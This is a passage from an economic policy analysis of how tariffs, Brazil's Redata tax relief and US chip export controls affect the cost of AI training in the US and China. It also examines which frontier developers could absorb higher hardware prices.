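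They largely agreed with CCIA about a tariff that did apply to the hardware, warning that a higher rate on Taiwan would badly weaken American companies' incentive to build AI data centers at home. A broad version of Phase 2 would have this effect, especially if it applied to all countries, as the current chip tariff does, because companies could no longer avoid the tariff by importing hardware through Mexico.

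Patel and colleagues also noted that governments have no good way to tax data as it crosses a border. A company could therefore train a model in Canada and use it in the United States without paying duty on either the servers or the finished model. Training is easier to move than many other kinds of computing because the machines don't have to respond quickly to users.

### Brazil's taxes on data-center equipment

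Brazil offers some evidence that heavy taxes on this equipment can push computing work abroad. It has cheap renewable power and good undersea cable connections, but only about 2% of the world's data centers. Running one there costs about 30% more than abroad, mainly because of taxes on equipment, and data centers in other countries handle about 60% of Brazil's digital workloads. These figures come from a bill to reduce the taxes, printed with *Nota Cetad/Coest nº 013* (2026), a cost estimate by Receita Federal, the federal tax authority.

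The Brazilian case fits the idea that equipment taxes push computing abroad, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The bill's sponsor had a reason to emphasize the taxes' harm, and the 30% and 60% figures don't show what would have happened without the taxes. Foreign cloud companies might have served much of Brazil from the United States anyway, because large existing campuses are cheap to expand. The bill's 30% figure is also for several taxes combined, not a tariff alone.

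President Lula created Redata, the government's relief program, by provisional measure in September 2025, but Congress let the measure expire without a vote. A new bill followed in February 2026. The Senate approved it on 1 September, and two days later Congress passed a companion bill that the tax relief needed to take effect, according to the law firm BMA (2026). Lula signed the program into law on 15 September as Law 15.504.

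Redata suspends import duty, a federal tax on industrial products (IPI) and two federal levies on sales and imports (PIS and Cofins) when an approved data center buys equipment. The suspension becomes permanent if the company meets certain conditions. Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, from the lower house's news service, lists the main ones:

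- The data center must run entirely on renewable or low-emission power.
- The company must invest the equivalent of 2% of the value of the tax-free equipment in Brazil.
- It must supply at least 10% of the new capacity to the Brazilian market, or spend another 10% of the equipment's value on research and development.

Under the bill, the import-duty relief lasts five years, but all the other benefits end on 31 December 2026. The law firm Machado Meyer therefore advised companies, in *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*, that the combined benefits would be strongest in 2026. Receita Federal put the program's cost at R$0.44 billion a month in 2026, including R$0.08 billion for import duty. More than four-fifths of the monthly relief would therefore end three and a half months after the law was signed.

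This also makes the official cost for 2026 look too high. Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026) puts it at R$5.2 billion, about twelve times the monthly figure. At that rate, relief that began in mid-September would cost closer to R$1.5 billion by the end of the year. The estimate for each of the next two years is about R$1 billion, nearly all of it import duty.

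The other tax breaks end because Brazil is replacing several of its consumption taxes, starting in January 2027. The old rates won't simply return, and the price of a server in Brazil will depend partly on how the new taxes treat it. Before Lula signed the law, the industry ministry warned that the tax reform would limit Redata's benefits (Ghirotto, Pupo and Fafá, 2026, *Antes de sanção, MDIC avisou que Redata teria efeitos limitados*).

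As of early September, Brazil's states had postponed a decision on cutting their own sales tax on data-center equipment by up to 90%, according to Queiroz (2026), *Redata não encerra guerra dos equipamentos*. Local manufacturers were also lobbying against relief for imports that compete with Brazilian products. The bill limits import-duty relief to goods on a government list, mainly those with no Brazilian equivalent.

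Redata is too new to show whether removing the taxes brings data centers back. It could eventually be a better test than Brazil's past, because economists could compare investment before and after the change. Even a few large projects would stand out, since in February Receita Federal found so little AI computing in the country that it had to base its estimate partly on data from similar industries.

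### The 1991 duty on laptop screens

The United States has taxed a key computer part before. In 1991 the Commerce Department put an anti-dumping duty of 62.67% on active-matrix liquid-crystal displays from Japan, after American display makers complained that Japanese companies were selling them too cheaply. Japan made nearly all of these displays, so laptop makers had no good alternative.

The duty covered screens imported separately but not those inside finished laptops, so a company could avoid it by assembling its laptops abroad. Several computer makers, including Apple, moved laptop assembly out of the United States or planned to. The duty probably doesn't explain every move, since lower costs were already drawing electronics assembly overseas. The Commerce Department revoked the duty on active-matrix displays in 1993, after the main American producer stopped supporting it.

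A tariff on AI servers would create a similar incentive, because the servers would be taxed but the computation they produce could enter the country duty-free. But a laptop maker could shift work to an existing foreign factory within months, while an AI company would need a new building and hundreds of megawatts of power. The 1991 rate was also two and a half times as high as a 25% tariff. The case is good evidence that companies look for the untaxed version of a product, but a poor guide to how many data centers would move.

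### Has server assembly moved instead?

Server factories are much easier to move than data centers, so tariffs should shift server assembly first. In May 2025, S&P Global's *Tariff Trouble* predicted that the government's investigation of chip imports could push server makers toward Mexico or the United States.

The trade figures don't show a shift to Mexico. Mexico historically supplied 75–80% of US server imports, but its share had fallen to about two-thirds by 2023–2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Counting only imports from Mexico and Taiwan, Mexico's share was 48% in 2025, according to CSIS, and 46% in the first half of 2026, according to Banamex. The dollar value of Mexico's exports grew rapidly, but Taiwan's grew faster.

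Tariffs didn't reverse this trend because servers could enter duty-free from either Taiwan or Mexico, so companies saved nothing on tariffs by finishing them in Mexico. Taiwan already made most of the boards for AI servers, and its share of imports grew as AI servers replaced ordinary ones.

Companies prepared for tariffs. Foxconn was building a $900 million plant in Mexico for Nvidia's GB200 servers in April 2025, and Patel and colleagues saw early signs that Mexican suppliers were responding to the tariff threat. US server imports in the first quarter of 2025 were 111% higher than a year earlier. S&P Global attributed part of the rise in data-center imports to companies buying before the tariffs began, but demand was also growing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was stockpiling.

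The evidence for a move to Texas mostly concerns new capacity. Foxconn already assembled racks in Austin. In April 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, Nvidia said it would build AI supercomputers with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in the Dallas area. The timing suggests the tariff threat played some part. But US server imports kept growing through the first half of 2026, so any new American production added to imports more than it replaced them.

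Phase 2 could change this, depending on which goods it covers. A tariff on finished servers that exempted loose chips would encourage companies to assemble servers in the United States, but CSIS expects that expanding the necessary factories would take several years. Doing so would save companies much less if the tariff also covered the circuit boards on which the accelerators arrive, because those boards make up most of a server's value.

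## How do export controls change the cost of training in China?

Export controls raise the cost of training in China by an amount that depends on how a company gets its chips. In early December 2026, the black-market price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators was more than five times the US price. But Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, presumably at close to world prices, until a US rule began to close that route in November. Chinese-made chips cost more per unit of computation than Nvidia's do in the United States, and there aren't enough of them.

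### How a quantity limit differs from a tariff

Unlike a tariff, a limit on quantity raises the price by whatever it takes to bring demand down to the available supply.

Suppose that Chinese companies would buy 100,000 accelerators a year at $40,000 each, and that the number they buy is inversely proportional to the price. The table compares a 25% Chinese tariff, passed on in full to buyers, with an export limit of 20,000 accelerators a year.

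| | 25% tariff | Limit of 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Chips bought | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Total paid above the world price | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Who receives it | The treasury | Whoever sells the scarce chips |
| Price if demand doubles | $50,000 | $400,000 |

The tariff equivalent is the Chinese price divided by the world price, minus one. Here the limit has a tariff equivalent of 400%. More generally, if the limit cuts purchases from Q₀ to Q and ε is the demand elasticity,

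tariff equivalent = (Q₀/Q)^(1/ε) − 1

If buyers were twice as sensitive to price (ε = 2), the same limit would have a tariff equivalent of only 124%. The tariff equivalent also changes when demand changes, even if the law stays the same.

The extra money paid for scarce chips can go to others besides smugglers. A Chinese cloud company that bought its servers before prices rose can charge more for them. If Nvidia gets a licence to sell a small batch at its ordinary price, the buyers who get those chips save the difference between that price and the market price. Part of a smuggler's markup covers detours, seized shipments and the risk of prison, so it isn't profit.

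### What smuggled servers cost

The best-documented Chinese prices are for the eight-GPU B300 server. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, put the price at $1 million in China and about $550,000 in the US. *倒卖B300*, an investigation of the resale trade by the Chinese magazine 财经杂志, gave the same US price in October. More recently, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a Chinese price of $2.8 million, and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a price of $3 million from the *South China Morning Post*.

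| Date | Price in China | US price | Tariff equivalent | Source for the Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.57 million) | $0.50 million | 14% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | $0.55 million | 82% | The Standard |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $0.55 million | Over 300% | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $0.55 million | About 360% | 财经杂志 |
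| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $0.55 million | About 410% | Downing |
| 3 December 2026 | $3.0 million | $0.55 million | About 445% | 方 |

In late 2025, the ban on B300 sales raised costs for a buyer in China about as much as a 14% tariff would have. Tighter enforcement and growing demand caused most of the later increase. Reuters' sources linked the spring shortage to the US prosecution in March of a co-founder of Supermicro, one of Nvidia's server partners. Chinese technology companies also wanted more servers to run their models for customers.

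In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported that servers with eight B200s sold in China for $420,000–490,000, which it called a 50% markup. That markup looks too high, because it implies a normal price of only about $280,000–330,000. At the $40,000 per B200 that Temple 8 gives for late 2025, the GPUs alone would cost $320,000 and a whole server perhaps $450,000, so the true markup in mid-2025 may have been close to zero.

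The estimates for late 2026 are uncertain too. If the US price had risen to $750,000 by December, for example because of the memory shortage, the tariff equivalent would be 300% instead of 445%. The Chinese figures are also asking prices in a market full of fraud. One dealer interviewed by 财经杂志 spent two months looking for B300s without completing a sale. His best offer was one server, on the condition that the buyer also order about eight more for later delivery. By December, resellers in Shenzhen had none left.

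Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled servers, so their buyers get less than American customers do. The difference in price therefore understates the buyers' disadvantage.

The shortage has also spread to hardware that developers would otherwise have replaced. According to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, the price of a server with five-year-old A100 chips roughly tripled within months, to as much as 600,000 yuan. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports that a workstation card popular with AI startups went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 yuan during 2026.

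**Rents** rose much less than purchase prices, at least at first. In April, The Standard reported that rentals cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. For an eight-GPU server, that is about $4.65 per GPU per hour. Ornn's US index for the slightly older B200 was $4.95 that month, so a developer renting inside China may have paid no more than an American one. Rents probably rose less because many owners had bought their servers at the old price. A buyer who paid 7 million yuan would have needed 37 months of rent at that rate to recover the price, before electricity costs.

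Training costs much more for a developer that has to buy servers at black-market prices. If servers make up 60% of the cost of a run, as in Epoch AI's model, an 82% markup on servers adds about 49% to the total and a 445% markup adds 267%. At the higher markup, a run that costs $1 billion in the United States would cost about $3.7 billion in China. Few frontier developers are likely to have paid such high markups for a whole cluster, because they had cheaper ways to get computing power.

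### The 25% charge on the H200

The US government allows some sales of the H200, an older and less powerful accelerator, and collects 25% on them through the chip tariff described earlier. Under a licensing rule that took effect with the tariff on 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department considers applications case by case instead of normally refusing them (Federal Register, 2026).

Under the licensing rule, all the chips have to enter the United States, where the importer pays a duty it can't reclaim. An independent American laboratory must test them there. It needs to test only a sample from each batch, but the easier licensing policy applies only to exports from the United States. The department still presumes that it will refuse a license for chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government chose an import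 duty.

A 25% tariff isn't quite the same as a 25% share of sales, which is how news reports such as China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) often describe the charge. If a chip enters the country at a value of $100 and Nvidia adds the $25 duty to its price, the government gets 20% of the $125 that the Chinese customer pays.

The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the manufacturer has shipped to US customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay US orders or use factory capacity needed for them.

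As with a tariff on American buyers during a shortage, Nvidia can pass on the 25% charge only if it sells H200s for less than its customers would be willing to pay. Chinese customers pay so much for other restricted chips that they could probably absorb the charge, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed enough about its H200 prices to tell whether it passes the charge on.

**Sales have been small.** The US and Chinese governments had both approved H200 exports to China but disagreed about the conditions, so Nvidia had still not shipped any by the end of April. By September it had sent some chips, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

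According to Nvidia's accounts, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter ending in July, or less than $890 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips. The duty on those sales would be at most about $220 million. A cluster of that many chips would be insignificant to OpenAI or Google, but it could matter to a Chinese startup.

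### China's own barriers

The Chinese government also restricts the import and use of foreign chips. The *Financial Times*, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that Chinese customs had frozen imports of chips that buyers could legally bring in. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove any foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete.

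China's import barriers account for part of the black-market markup, and US export controls for the rest. If Beijing let companies import H200s freely, up to the US limit, some companies would stop bidding for smuggled B300s and the price of those B300s would fall. No one can say by how much, because the two governments have tightened and loosened their rules at overlapping times.

Beijing accepts higher costs for its AI developers because it wants to build up domestic chipmakers, which get more customers and can charge more while foreign chips are scarce. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have used the dispute over the H200 to win business from Nvidia, which still had 55% of the Chinese market in April, according to The Standard. Some provinces also help by cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips, according to a November 2025 *Financial Times*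 report.

The biggest Chinese technology companies are moving more of their spending to domestic suppliers. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Tencent may now move as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, or most of that budget if it loses access to Nvidia hardware entirely. Alibaba plans to buy more from its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself.

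Chinese AI companies may not be able to get as many Chinese chips as they want. Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, and US rules make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad. TSMC has suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and steered them toward manufacturing processes that are more than a decade old. If AI companies shift spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers, the price of Chinese chips could therefore rise without much increase in production.

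### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid both governments' import barriers by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand. A data center there bought the chips legally, and engineers in China used them over the internet. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

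Chinese renters competed with customers from everywhere else, so the export ban had little effect on the rental price. Nvidia had begun to limit rentals to Chinese customers before the government acted. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers.

The US Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how it works:

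- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.
- A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary doesn't help.
- Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies.
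- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the buyer is an American company.

"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, using the same measure as the chip tariff. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 333 B200s, or 42 eight-GPU servers. AI developers often rent 24,000 to 48,000 accelerators in a single long-term agreement. The limit allows experiments but not a frontier training run. Developers can't avoid it by splitting a run between connected sites, because the rule adds up the scores of linked data centers.

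B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, according to 方, while the hourly price in the United States fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Asian data centers were trying to rent the capacity to American customers instead.

Together, these changes raised Chinese rents by about 18% relative to American ones (1.10 ÷ 0.93). This is a better measure of the rule's early effect than the black-market price of a server, because it compares the same chip over a few weeks. It is still approximate, because some of the US decline may have come before the rule and tighter credit was also pushing US rents down. The effect could grow a lot after the 90 days end.

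#### Paying in time instead of money

A company that can't get enough chips at any price has to release its models later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If computing power alone determined the time between releases, a doubling would mean that about half of the computing power Moonshot uses is overseas.

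Z.ai has already fallen behind. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but people familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another cause is that Z.ai was struggling with American companies' defenses against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation saves computing power, so losing it makes the loss of rented chips worse, and vice versa.

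Large companies are also cutting back. Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to grow more slowly and Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule sets everyone in China back.

All of this depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance don't know that yet, so they haven't decided how much spending to move.

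### What the same computation costs on Chinese chips

Huawei's accelerators are slower than Nvidia's, so Huawei connects more of them. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 chips, with Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72. The Huawei system was about 1.7 times as fast but used almost four times as much power. The *Financial Times* reported that it cost about $8.2 million, compared with about $3 million for the Nvidia rack.

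The next table uses these figures in an original calculation. It spreads the purchase price over five years at a 10% cost of capital and takes the electricity price and cooling overhead from Epoch AI. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack, at the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
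| Hardware cost per petaflop per year | $7,200 | $4,400 |
| Electricity per petaflop per year | $1,600 | $700 |
| **Total** | **$8,800** | **$5,100** |

On paper, the same computation costs about 73% more on Huawei's system. Electricity is a small part of the difference, even though Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much for the same work. If a local government paid half the electricity bill, the extra cost would fall to about 58%.

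Software makes the cost difference larger. Most AI code runs on Nvidia's software, so engineers have to adapt and debug it for Huawei's. Until they finish, the chips spend more time idle. If Huawei's system achieved a share of its theoretical speed only three-quarters as large as Nvidia's, the same useful work would cost 2.3 times as much as on Nvidia's system.

Paying a hundred engineers $300,000 each for a year would add 3% to a $1 billion computing budget, but 30% to a $100 million one. Sometimes the engineers' work fails altogether. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

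A developer in China can't buy Nvidia's rack at the US price. By the same calculation, Huawei's system becomes cheaper once Nvidia hardware costs 84% more than in the United States, or 150% more after allowing for the software problems. The black-market markup had passed 150% by September 2026. Companies still looking for B300s at five times the US price must either be unable to get enough Huawei chips or find them much less useful than the calculation assumes, and probably both.

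These systems are from 2025. Nvidia has since started selling Vera Rubin, which does far more work per unit of power, so Huawei's 2025 system would compare less favorably with the hardware now going into American data centers.

### Do the controls widen the gap between US and Chinese models?

People who think so point to the delays at Moonshot and Z.ai. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors because of the controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and the crackdown on distillation. Industry executives and analysts told Reuters that relying on domestic chips could slow model development, and that those chips might never catch up with Nvidia's.

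Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls help create Chinese competitors, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will pay for the development of chips that eventually replace Nvidia's. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Tencent's and Alibaba's new spending plans are consistent with it. Poe Zhao, who publishes the newsletter Hello China Tech, said that Nvidia's chips still make top-level work easier "but they are no longer the only path".

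The two sides are partly talking about different periods. The controls could slow Chinese developers in 2027 and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in 2032. Whether that happens depends mostly on how quickly Chinese factories can make more advanced chips, and separate US restrictions on manufacturing are meant to slow that progress.

Chinese developers have kept up surprisingly well so far. Their models' share of tokens used worldwide rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported in The Standard. But many customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, so greater use doesn't necessarily mean greater capability.

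A better measure is how many months earlier an American model reached the best Chinese model's score on a common set of tests. Sebastian Raschka examines this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American models were still some months ahead. The real gap may be wider than public tests show, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

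A gap measured in months also depends on how often companies release models. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its best model is three months old on average and six months old just before the next release. With a year between releases, those ages would be six and twelve months. The average gap would grow by three months and the largest gap by six, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before.

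This evidence cannot yet show the effect of the November rule. Existing overseas data centers can keep serving Chinese customers until mid-February, and much of the training for models released this winter took place before the rule existed. GLM-5.5 may be the first flagship model whose release date the rule clearly affects, but defenses against distillation had already delayed it, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

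## Do higher hardware prices change who can train frontier models?

A broad 25% US tariff would probably delay an American developer by two to four weeks. That is too short a delay to force any of the largest companies to stop training frontier models, and most small companies couldn't afford such training even without a tariff. Exemptions could matter more, because a company that pays no duty has an advantage over every rival that does.

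### From a higher price to a delay

Suppose a developer sticks to the training budget it had planned before a tariff. If its costs rise by a fraction c, it can buy only 1/(1 + c) of the computing power it expected. A 12.4% cost increase, for example, leaves it with 11% less. If it had planned to multiply its training compute by g each year, it reaches every level of compute late by

delay in days = 365 × ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

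The faster compute grows, the sooner that growth makes up for a price increase. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The recent trend is less certain because the leading American companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025.

| Growth in compute per year | Delay if costs rise 7.2% | Delay if costs rise 12.4% | Delay if costs rise 25% |
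|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (Epoch AI's estimate) | 16 days | 27 days | 51 days |
| 4× (low end of the interval) | 18 days | 31 days | 59 days |
| 3.6× (runs stop getting longer) | 20 days | 33 days | 64 days |
| 1.49× (flat budget) | 64 days | 107 days | 204 days |

The 7.2% and 12.4% columns are the earlier estimates for a 25% tariff at 53% and 92% pass-through. A 25% cost increase would require a tariff of about 50%.

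The third row allows for a likely slowdown. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

The last row is for a developer whose budget doesn't grow, such as a university with a fixed grant. Its computing power grows only because chips improve, providing about 49% more computing power per dollar each year. The same tariff therefore delays it by three and a half months instead of one.

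A delay of 27 days makes little difference to capability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, has been rising by about 14 points a year, or one point every 26 days. The loss would probably be less than a point, because some progress comes from better algorithms. The same formula gives a delay of nearly ten months for a Chinese developer that bought all its servers at December's black-market price.

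### When the formula fails

The formula assumes a developer won't spend more than it planned. But the cost of frontier training has been growing 3.5-fold a year, so a typical budget grows by 12.4% in about 34 days. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company whose budget is growing that fast could probably keep to its schedule by having its investors bear the extra cost.

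The formula can also fail when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can still sell every accelerator it makes, a tariff doesn't reduce the total number of accelerators, and a developer that pays the higher price isn't delayed. The chips that other buyers can no longer afford go to whoever is next in the queue. A tariff can therefore move computing power from poorer companies to richer ones. The shortage seems likely to last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew three- to fourfold.

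The formula may understate the harm to a company that depends on outside funding. A developer with 11% less computing power can still train a somewhat smaller model, but a data center that loses its loan provides none. A startup faces a similar problem if investors will put up $1 billion for a cluster that now costs $1.1 billion and nobody else will cover the difference.

The formula also compares a developer with its own plans, not with its rivals. If every American company pays the same tariff and responds in the same way, they all fall behind schedule, and only developers abroad gain on them.

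### Which developers could absorb the cost?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest AI developers had at the end of 2025. It converts all their chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Mostly rented |
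| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Mostly owned by Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Mostly owned by Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | Mostly its own |

#### Hyperscalers

CSIS argued in 2025 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could absorb a tariff because they had so much cash. They are less able to do so now. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put hyperscalers' expected investment for the year at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If that happened, a tariff would force them to borrow more, draw on savings or build less, though they can still borrow far more cheaply than most of their competitors.

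Google has an additional advantage because it designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, which cost it less than Nvidia's chips would. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware for a given computation costs Google $60 and costs a company that buys from Nvidia $100. A 25% tariff adds $15 to Google's cost and $25 to the other company's, so the gap grows from $40 to $50. There are enough TPUs for this to matter. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

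#### AI companies that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a tariff would affect them through the prices in new rental contracts. Their spending has grown quickly enough for them to outbid most other customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Anthropic's annualized revenue also grew quickly, from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. A 7–12% cost increase doesn't seem large enough to change that conclusion.

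Large renters can also take over machines that are already in the country. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in GPU rents in early 2026, which smaller customers also had to pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20%, their computing power grows a third faster than the world's, and they use about 80% of the total within five years. So frontier training could become much more concentrated even without tariff increases.

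#### Independent developers, startups and universities

Independent data-center developers are the most exposed because they depend on borrowed money. Few of them train frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies like CoreWeave. If a tariff stopped a CoreWeave project, the tenant might not be able to replace the lost capacity for a year or more, even though it could have afforded a higher rent.

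The tariff would affect startups and universities mainly in smaller projects, because hardly any of them train frontier models. If server prices rose 25%, a university buying with a fixed grant would get 20% fewer servers, and it couldn't count on rising revenue to make up the difference.

#### Developers outside the United States

A developer in Canada or France wouldn't pay a US tariff on servers it installed at home. In the earlier two-region example, its hardware became 10–14% cheaper when chip supply couldn't fully adjust, but it would save nothing while Nvidia was rationing chips.

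American developers' lead in scale limits how much this would help their foreign rivals. American companies own all five developers in the table. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. A few weeks' delay for American companies wouldn't close a gap of that size. American developers could also avoid the tariff by renting servers abroad.

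### Would tariffs price out small companies?

In an August 2025 analysis of a 100% chip tariff, CSIS warned that higher server costs would price smaller AI labs and startups out of frontier computing entirely. It described these companies as having annual budgets under $10 million.

A company with a budget of $10 million a year was already far from the frontier. The most expensive training run by mid-2026 probably cost about $400 million. Even if the company spent its whole budget on one run, it could afford only a fortieth of the computing power used in that run. If the computing power used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, the company would be about 2.3 years behind.

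At CSIS's highest estimate of server prices, training would cost about 45% more, as calculated earlier. If the largest developers raised their budgets enough to stay on schedule, the small company would be about 2.5 years behind them, slightly further than without the tariff.

Small companies have also faced a price increase of this size without a tariff. The rental price of a B200 rose by about 80% between January and early December 2026, even measured from the higher of the two January estimates.

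CSIS's warning makes more sense for companies that train smaller models or adapt existing ones. If their computing costs rose by 45%, the same budget would buy 31% less computing. The tariff could also exclude mid-sized developers, with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, if their investors were already unsure about paying for the next training run. There are far fewer of these developers than small startups, but they are the most likely new competitors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

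### When exemptions matter more than the rate

A high tariff that every company pays can affect competition less than a low tariff that only some pay. The next table shows the results of the earlier training-cost formula for a large and a small data center, assuming 92% pass-through.

| Tariff | Cost increase at a large site | Cost increase at a small site | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, no exemption | 12.4% | 12.4% | None |
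| 100%, no exemption | 50% | 50% | None |
| 25%, large sites exempt | 0% | 12.4% | 12.4 points |
| 10%, large sites exempt | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |

A uniform 100% tariff would hurt companies that couldn't raise the extra money, but it wouldn't make a small site more expensive relative to a large one. Even a 10% tariff would do that if the large site were exempt.

#### The 100-megawatt minimum

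The current data-center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, such a site costs at least $3.8 billion to build and equip. The 100-megawatt minimum has little effect today because the tariff covers so few chips. If the government kept the minimum under a broad 25% tariff, most builders could be excluded from the exemption unless they were already very large or had a very large backer.

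The 100-megawatt minimum would also encourage companies to build larger sites than they need. CCIA estimates that the tariff would add 15.6% to construction and equipment costs. A 90-megawatt site would then cost about $3.95 billion, more than an exempt site just over 100 megawatts. Any company planning a site of at least 87 megawatts would save money by building just over 100 instead, if it could get the extra power.

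A startup can benefit from the exemption without owning a large site, because it can rent accelerators from a company that does. The duty would mainly hurt small cloud companies and organizations that run their own clusters. If large, exempt sites supplied most of the new capacity, competition among them would determine the rental price. A small cloud company that had paid the duty couldn't charge more for the same chip, so its profit would shrink. Over time, more startups and universities would probably rent from the largest cloud companies.

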